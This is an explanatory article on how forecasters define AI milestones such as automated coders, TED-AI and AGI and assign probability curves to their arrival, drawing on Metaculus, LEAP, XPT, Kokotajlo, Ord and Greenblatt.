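# How forecasters assign probabilities to the arrival dates of advanced AI

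## Milestones, stages and what a timeline states

An AI timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a milestone, which is a named level of capability or effect. Forecasters have dated many milestones, from the automation of programming inside one company to machines that could do every job. Some survey AI researchers, others pool the guesses of volunteers on forecasting websites, and others build mathematical models of how the technology grows. Most of the resulting dates have moved closer in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

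Such forecasts usually reach the public in a short form like "AGI in four years". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything. The phrase is hard to check because it can be read in several ways. The speaker may mean a system that matches an ordinary worker or one that beats every expert. The four years may run until the system exists in a laboratory or until it has changed the economy. The speaker may also be giving the most likely arrival date or the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

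### The milestones in use

Careful forecasters tend to replace the term AGI with narrower milestones. In the notes to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project explains that it has largely abandoned the term and keeps it as a loose name for several more precise milestones. Sarma and colleagues still use it, mainly for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The milestones below are ordered roughly by the dates forecasters give them, and several set a higher bar than that definition.

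| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
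| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation entirely |

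The order is rough because the dates come from different people, but AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI are successive points in the AI Futures Model. AI automates coding first. It then acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. After that, its general ability reaches and then passes the level of the best human experts. The forecasters date AC from measured trends and date the later milestones by modelling the gaps between them. Those gaps vary a great deal. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations ASI arrives within months of SAR, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

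The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from surveys. When Katja Grace and colleagues polled AI researchers in 2023, the median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The 2047 date uses a harder definition of HLMI than an older one, listed by Sarma and colleagues, which requires only that machines can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

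Transformative AI, unlike the other milestones, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in 2016 at the funder Open Philanthropy, using the agricultural and industrial revolutions as yardsticks. Modellers have often translated it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, defines it more loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims ran against ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. People could argue for years over whether a milestone defined in such terms had been reached.

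### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasters who agree on a milestone may still be dating different stages of it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have worked the capability into widely used products or routines. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

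In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because computer scientists typically forecast when the capability will arrive and economists forecast when it will transform the economy. The 15 years between the two forecasts could be the time the technology takes to spread.

How long that takes is disputed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues counter that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. However, the ChatGPT figure measures only how fast people took up a product. They could still take a long time to get more output from it, which is the delay the factory figure measures.

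Most of the milestones in the table mark when a capability arrives, even AC, which is defined by what a company would prefer. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage. FAOL is harder to place because Sarma and colleagues treat it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, while the survey, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, asked about occupations becoming "fully automatable". Under that wording, 2116 is a forecast of when machines could do the work, and people may keep doing it long afterwards.

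The stage that matters depends on how the forecast will be used. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, so people responsible for safety and security need the capability date. People who plan schools or unemployment insurance can usually watch the later stages and adjust.

### A timeline as a curve

Once the milestone and the stage are fixed, a complete timeline is a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. F never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2031. The probability that it arrives during year t is F(t) − F(t−1). If the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the probability that it never does.

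People condense the curve into a few standard numbers:

- The mode is the single most likely year, where the curve climbs most steeply.
- The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%.
- The 80% interval runs from the year in which it passes 10% to the year in which it passes 90%. This leaves one chance in ten that the milestone arrives earlier, and one in ten that it arrives later or not at all.
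- The mean is the average of all the possible arrival years, each weighted by its probability.

The mode, median and mean would nearly coincide on a symmetrical curve, but AI timelines are usually lopsided. Eli Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Model, gave a typical one for AC in December 2025. He put the median in mid-2032, the 10% point five years earlier, in mid-2027, and the 90% point more than fifty years later, in 2085. When the right tail is this long, the mode generally comes before the median, and the mean, if there is one, comes after it.

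A forecast of when a milestone will arrive often has no finite mean, because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 95% chance of arriving at some point, with an average arrival year of 2035 in those cases, and a 5% chance of never arriving. To average over all the cases, she has to replace "never" with some year N, and the mean becomes 0.95 × 2035 + 0.05 × N. The mean is 2083 if N is 3000, 2433 if N is 10,000, and past the year 51,000 if N is one million. No value of N is right, since "never" lies beyond all of them, so the mean is infinite or undefined. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of never arriving has this effect, although the mean then grows more slowly as N increases. The forecaster can still report a conditional mean, 2035 here, as long as she adds that it covers only the cases in which the milestone arrives.

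A forecast that gives some probability to "never" can still have a median year, because the median depends only on when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, not on how far off the remaining cases lie. But if "never" gets more than 50%, the forecast has no median year, and if it gets more than 10%, the 80% interval has no upper end.

### One forecaster's curve for TED-AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for short timelines. He publishes whole curves, and Ord took the one for TED-AI that was current in March 2026 and read it closely. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI arrives by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the curve by American presidential terms:

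| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 100% |

(Ord speaks of transformative AI when he gives these percentages, though the curve is for TED-AI. The slip from a capability to its effects is an easy one to make.)

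The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts the median more exactly, in December 2030, which shows how lopsided the curve is. The curve rises from 28% in January 2029 to 50% at the median, or about 11 percentage points a year. It then rises by about 6 points a year until the presidential term ends in January 2033, and by about 3 points a year over the following term.

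The upper end of the interval is less certain than the other figures. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. If by AGI he meant TED-AI, his curve passes 90% before 2050, somewhat earlier than Ord puts it.

Both "2028" and "2030" are fair summaries of Kokotajlo's forecast. He thinks no year is more likely than 2028, although he gives almost a three in four chance that TED-AI comes later. 2030 is the date with even odds, and from early 2026 it becomes "in four years". Ord objects that almost everyone would hear this as something like "between 3 and 5 years". The two years up to December 2030 roughly match that window, and Kokotajlo gives only a 22% chance that TED-AI arrives in them. Ord prefers what an intelligent policymaker might say on seeing the curve, which is that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six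 presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance of its falling outside even that range. Ord concedes that "no idea" undersells the curve. It undersells it by a fair amount, because someone with no idea would have no grounds for giving a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033.

Longer timelines lose just as much information when someone shortens them to a phrase. According to the notes for the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thinks transformative AI is "likely a decade away". But the distribution in his essay has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

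The full curve also shows how a forecast should change as time passes without the milestone being reached. Suppose January 2029 comes without TED-AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He would drop the 28 percentage points he had given to earlier dates and scale the remaining 72 up to 100. His probability for the next term would rise from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%, and his median would move from December 2030 to early 2033. A newspaper could report that he had pushed his forecast back two years, although he would only have ruled out dates that had passed.

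Reporters made a related mistake after the December 2025 model came out, when the Guardian and several other papers compared the old mode of 2027 with a number from the new model. The AI Futures Project objected that the new number was not a mode. It was the date the model produces with every input at its median value, which is not strictly a median either and can differ a good deal from the median of all the simulations. The papers also took the result for Kokotajlo's view, but the inputs were Lifland's. The two forecasters' medians still moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year counts as its midpoint, those are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years.

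The curve has moved again since Ord read it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reports slightly shorter timelines still. It also makes the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes government intervention, for example. Before then, the forecasters had not settled whether their dates were for the actual world or for one where nobody slows AI down. Anyone who gives such a slowdown a real chance has to move the dates later before using them as forecasts of the actual world.

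## Milestones described in words

Most of the milestones forecasters use are descriptions rather than tests. The definition of TED-AI, for instance, gives a fair idea of what such a system would be like, but it doesn't name a test that a system could pass on a particular day. Forecasters still estimate when such milestones will arrive because what they care about often has no test. For example, there is no benchmark for how long is left to make advanced AI safe, and a benchmark written today may measure the wrong thing by the time it matters.

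### The cloud

Ord defends descriptions with a story about hikers who see a mountain rising through a cloud. As they climb, the haze thickens and then thins so gradually that none of them can say when they entered the cloud or when they left. But thinking in terms of "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" still helped them prepare in the valley, where they packed ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Both ideas help people plan from a distance but become less useful close up. He thinks AI is already in the haze. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he accepts that the point is debatable.

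A vaguely defined milestone causes more problems for some forecasts than for others. A three-year argument over whether the milestone has arrived would hardly matter to Ord's forecast, which has an 80% interval of three to 100 years, but it would matter a great deal to a forecast of "within two years", because the argument could last longer than the two years.

A reader who replied to Ord's essay thought that Ord's own threshold was too vague to settle anything. Ord's definition of transformative AI includes a possible takeover and a doubled rate of progress, and he also gives the example of AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The reader objected that these are quite different events and that each is vague in itself. It is unclear how anyone would establish that AI could take over, or how "permanently unemployable" differs from unemployed. On this view, Ord's threshold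 will fail in the same way as AGI once AI gets close to it.

Ord agreed that his examples are vague and could happen at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for work on AI safety. If he instead forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. The last 1% of jobs could move the date by years without affecting the deadline, since people may reserve some of them for humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

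The second forecast, from the proxy to transformative AI, can matter as much as the first. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI can replace 99% of remote jobs by 2032. She gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by then if this happens and a 10% chance if it does not. Her probability for transformative AI by 2032 is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. A colleague who changes only the 80% to 50% gets 26%, and evidence about remote jobs will not settle their disagreement. Ord is therefore right that a precise proxy leaves the vague part of the problem unsolved. However, people can score a forecast of the proxy, which they will not be able to do in the same way with Ord's own curve.

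### Averaging over readings

Vagueness also has an effect on the probability itself. If a phrase has several sharper readings, the chance that it comes true by a given year is an average over those readings, weighted by how likely the speaker is to mean each one. With three readings, the formula is

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t),

where each F is the timeline for one reading and the weights w add up to 1. The numbers below are invented, for a speaker who has promised "human-level AI".

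| Reading | Chance that the speaker means it | Chance by end of 2032 | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most office tasks as well as an ordinary worker | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Matches the best experts in every intellectual field | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Can do every job, including physical ones | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | 49% | 77% |

For 2032 the sum is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.49, or 49%. A listener who agrees with every forecast in the table, but thinks the speaker probably means every job, might use weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, which give 31%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from how each person interprets the phrase.

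The average also hides how much the forecasts differ between readings. Its median falls just after 2032, but the probability passes 50% before then under the office-worker reading and after 2040 under the every-job reading. Better evidence about AI would sharpen the forecasts in the table but wouldn't change the weights. Those would change only if the speaker said what he meant or someone else worked it out from his words.

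### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a forecast in March 2025 that is a good test case. It appeared in a post about the company's recommendations for the White House's AI action plan: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described them in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. They can do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

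In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, worked out what a system of this kind would have to be able to do. He inferred three abilities:

- It could carry on AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- It could do virtually all the remote scientific research work of any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
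- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take on a substantial fraction of that work in America, perhaps over a quarter.

All three concern what AI can do, so a company that kept its system secret could still fulfil the prediction. Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, then extended it to the first half to be charitable. He said the prediction would be clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. He put most weight on the automation of AI research, which employees of AI companies should find fairly easy to judge.

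Greenblatt inferred this operationalisation and asked for corrections. Amodei might have meant a machine with the talents of a single laureate. Such a machine could fill any one job in a company but still lack the variety of minds that a whole research organisation needs, in which case it would not automate AI research. Greenblatt set this reading aside because it fits badly with the phrase "country of geniuses". Greenblatt also had to interpret the probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in the submission itself Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge" by then, so Greenblatt settled on about 50%.

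His own estimate was about 6%. To explain it, he worked out what would have to happen for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He started from the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a roughly equivalent system arrives in September 2027, and judged that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. He then had to fit 27 months of the scenario into 17 months, so he shortened each step to about 60% of its original length.

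| Date | What AI would have to do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Meet the full description of powerful AI |

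Measured trends suggested much slower progress. METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Greenblatt read METR's trend as implying that models at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He expected them to do worse on the messier work inside AI companies, so he halved METR's 50% horizons.

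He had some sympathy for the counter-argument that the trend rested on a short record, since AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier, and that companies had not yet made a serious effort to train models for long tasks. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would make a company's engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. But he thought a tenfold speed-up of engineering might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on other things. Even if AI automated all engineering in 2026, he considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not.

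Progress in the first half of 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The trend had put that level at the end of the year. If the model's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, as the same trend implies, halving it as Greenblatt does gives eight hours, or a working day. His schedule for Anthropic put that milestone in March 2026, while he expected it around December. On this one measure, progress was closer to Anthropic's timetable than to his.

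The later steps are much steeper, though, since the schedule goes from a day's work in March to many months' work in September. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if AI kept to the schedule through June 2026, he would still put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15%. Even Kokotajlo's April median for AC, which requires less than automating all AI research, was mid-2028. In late 2026, the prediction is therefore still open but looks unlikely to come true. If it fails, that alone would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because half of well-judged 50% forecasts fail.

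Amodei had also made a more easily checked prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt still thought the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster when it was probably writing most of the code they committed. The problem Ord raised with crisp proxies applies here too, since forecasters still have to estimate how much faster the work goes when AI writes 90% of the code.

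### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried another way of making descriptions scoreable. It regularly surveys a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 the institute's researchers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, and the panel is to judge which description fits best when that date arrives.

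In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs lasting five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years' worth of research in months or days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

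The researchers then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid-progress scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute announced these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The blogger titotal worked out how much the two can differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The average share she expects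 is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Her best answer is this share, rather than her 23% probability, because the institute penalises the square of her error. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Running the same calculation backwards shows that the published figure is compatible with very different probabilities of rapid progress. If a panelist with those expectations answers 23%, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, and p, her probability of rapid progress, is about 4%. If she expects the whole panel to choose correctly, p is 23%. If she thinks many panelists will refuse to call anything rapid, p is higher. Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one asked. One superforecaster (someone with a record of very accurate forecasts) admitted to misreading it, and titotal thinks many others probably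 did too, because the full text ran to three and a half pages.

The institute corrected the wording, and its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, however, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and a panel's vote provides an agreed answer for scoring forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the other panelists will say. titotal agreed that forecasts need to be scored but suggested asking first for the probability of rapid progress and then for a forecast of the panel's verdict. Readers could then tell whether a forecaster doubted that progress would be rapid or doubted the panel's judgment. When the institute later asked about AGI, it asked for the probability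 that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers were probabilities of an event rather than expected shares of a vote.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities. Economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, and superforecasters gave 12.6% to rapid. Both figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's 23%, but the respondents were different people, so the gap does not measure the effect of the wording. Karger and colleagues also still asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so the respondents' percentages include some uncertainty about how the panel would judge as well as about AI.

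Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents had no slower option, and Bouchard suspected that this anchored them to fast progress. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, begin with a slower one, in which progress stalls and capabilities stay largely where they are.

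One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question asks for the best match, so a panelist who expects a stall can choose "slow". He also said that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The best-match rule deals with the missing option, but it changes what the answers mean. Someone who chooses "slow" may expect the robots or may expect nothing new, so the 28% doesn't show whether AI will be able to do what the slow scenario describes. The reply also leaves the anchoring untested, which would take a second version of the question with a lower floor.

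### Tiers

A forecaster can set a minimum level for each milestone by arranging the descriptions as tiers and asking, for each tier, whether AI will have reached at least that tier. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a post on the blog Predictably, does this with tiers loosely based on a scale from Google DeepMind. Its two-year forecasts run to the end of 2027.

| Tier | Description | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
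|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "AGI-ish" | Better than at least half of people at over 20% of economically meaningful tasks, with people constantly involved | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| 2, replacement-level AGI | Better than over 90% of people at over 90% of tasks; human involvement usually does more harm than good | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 3, superintelligence | Better than everyone at every task, including physical ones | 5% | 20% | 25% |

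An AI that reaches one tier has also reached those below it, so subtraction gives the chance of each outcome. On the blogger's figures, there is a 50% chance that AI is still short of tier 1 at the end of 2030, an answer LEAP's respondents could not give. There is a 20% chance that it has reached only tier 1, a 10% chance that it has reached tier 2 but not tier 3, and a 20% chance that it has reached tier 3. The chance of stopping at tier 2 is low because the blogger expects superintelligence to follow soon after replacement-level AGI. In two thirds of the cases where AI has reached tier 2 by the end of 2030, it has also reached tier 3.

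The percentages make the tiers look more exact than they are. The blogger gives no list of tasks and no rule for counting them, so two people could disagree about whether AI beats half of humanity at 15% of tasks or at 25%. Each tier also combines ability with independence, which assumes that the two rise together. A system that outperformed nearly everyone at nearly every task but needed constant supervision would have tier 2 ability but tier 1 independence, so it would count only as tier 1, alongside far weaker systems. LEAP's "best match" wording accommodates such uneven progress better.

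The lower tiers may still be easier to date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed AI experts about five described scenarios, and the least far-reaching ones had the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. The Predictably blogger suggests this might be because tier 1 seems to need only more engineering, which progresses steadily, while tier 2 may need a research breakthrough that nobody can schedule. That is why the chance of tier 2 rises by only 10 points between 2030 and 2035, compared with 25 for tier 1.

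## Milestones defined by an event

An event-based definition uses an event that either happens or does not, instead of a description of AI. The event might be an AI reaching a certain test score, a company making a public statement, or a published statistic passing a set level. For instance, two people could settle in an afternoon whether a company had announced before 1 January 2031 that it had achieved AGI. Anyone could then compare the probability each forecaster had given with what happened.

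Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, need milestones defined by an event so that it's clear whom to pay. Even when the event is exact, the resolution criteria have to state what evidence counts, who rules on a disputed case and which date to record, since a system may exist for months before anyone tests it. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten complains that people in prediction markets are constantly caught out when these criteria are gamed.

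Forecasters of AI have used five main kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Test battery | One system passes four set tests | A demonstration, or a credible claim by the developer |
| Named judge | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | His word |
| Panel vote | More than half of a panel of experts agree that AGI exists | A count of votes |
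| Company announcement | A company announces that it has achieved AGI | The text of the announcement |
| Economic statistic | World output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% | Published figures |

Forecasting any of these milestones requires predicting something besides AI progress, such as a philosopher's opinion or an executive's decision to make an announcement. Ord keeps to vague milestones because a precise event would require this extra prediction.

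### Metaculus's test batteries

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, an easier one about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the "first general AI system". In both, a single system has to meet four requirements. An older version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists its criteria in full. The harder question's criteria appear in a copy on Manifold, a play-money market site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

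| Area | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Averages at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset covering many fields, with at least 75% in every one |
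| Mathematics or coding | Reaches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark with its first answer |
| Acting in an environment | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions when given a suitable robot body |

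In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together and presented as one general system.

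Either question can resolve without anyone running the tests, because a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The recorded date is the day someone first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the ruling comes much later.

The criteria have also changed since forecasting began. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the knowledge item required only the 90% average. Under the old rule, one weak subject could have delayed the milestone. Early and recent forecasts therefore refer to slightly different events.

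In late October 2026, the community median on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the first general AI system, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI therefore lay on dates that had already passed. This is possible under the rules because the judges could decide later that a system already announced had qualified. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that nobody has updated.

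The median for the harder question had moved almost two years earlier since March, when it was September 2032. The median for the easier question has moved later. It was 18 October 2025 on Metaculus when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. By August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was 19 April 2027, and it is now a few months later than that. AI improved a great deal over that time, so slow progress probably doesn't explain the change. One trader on the Manifold market was betting against 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a general system learn an old video game, so the date may now depend on when someone decides to do it.

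### Nick Bostrom as judge

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers.

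| Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A judge such as Nick Bostrom can weigh everything known about a system, including abilities that no one thought to test for in 2022, and developers can't train a model to satisfy him in the way they can train it to pass an exam. But forecasters also have to guess what he would count as AGI and whether he would say publicly that it had arrived. Superforecasters put 54 percentage points of probability on the years from 2050 to 2100, when Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be between 77 and 127. They must have either expected someone to stand in for him or ignored the judge and forecast the arrival of AGI itself.

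Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives forecasters a reason to take the questions seriously, but it doesn't test whether the group is right. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42%. The spread among the AI experts roughly tripled, but there were only five of them, so one person changing their answer could account for the increase.

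In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the organisers asked about AGI without naming a judge. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. For Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, linear interpolation between their 2050 and 2100 answers gives about 42% by 2070. Perhaps they thought he would recognise AGI well before it was cheap enough to replace everyone. The definition may not explain the whole difference, because the follow-up survey also had no rewards for accuracy and no group discussion, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it.

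### World output as the test

The follow-up survey also had an economic milestone. It counted transformative AI as having arrived if world output in any year, adjusted for inflation, exceeded 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the record year, the milestone isn't met just because the economy recovers from a slump. Statisticians publish the output figures regardless of anyone's views on AI.

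Superforecasters gave "transformative AI", defined by a level of economic growth, a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070, and experts gave it 16%. In the same survey, the two groups gave that level of growth by 2100 a 3% and 10% chance when the question didn't use the label. The figures for 2100 should be at least as high as those for 2070, but they are lower. Without the label, respondents seem to have thought about economic history rather than AI.

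AGI could also exist for years without meeting the XPT's economic definition. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters have estimated world growth five years after AGI. Their median is 7.41% a year and their upper quartile is 11.6%, so they give less than a one in four chance that growth at that point would be as high as 15%.

### A vote of the panel

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, the milestone is agreement among most members of the institute's expert panel, LEAP, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and asked the panelists how likely such agreement was before 2100. Their median answer was 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, their median estimate of the year was 2050.

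It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is a conditional median and covers only the cases in which the panel agrees this century. To get the chance of agreement by 2050 over all cases, multiply the two figures:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. If G(t) is the conditional curve, the median is the year t when 0.8 × G(t) = 0.5, so G(t) = 0.625. The conditional curve is at 50% in 2050 and must reach 100% by 2100, because it excludes every case without agreement by then. If it rose linearly between those dates, it would pass 62.5% in the middle of 2062. If it rose faster at first and then slowed, as most timelines do, it would pass 62.5% sooner. The published figures therefore suggest a median between 2050 and about 2062. The 80% interval has no upper end before 2100, because the unconditional curve reaches only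 80% by then.

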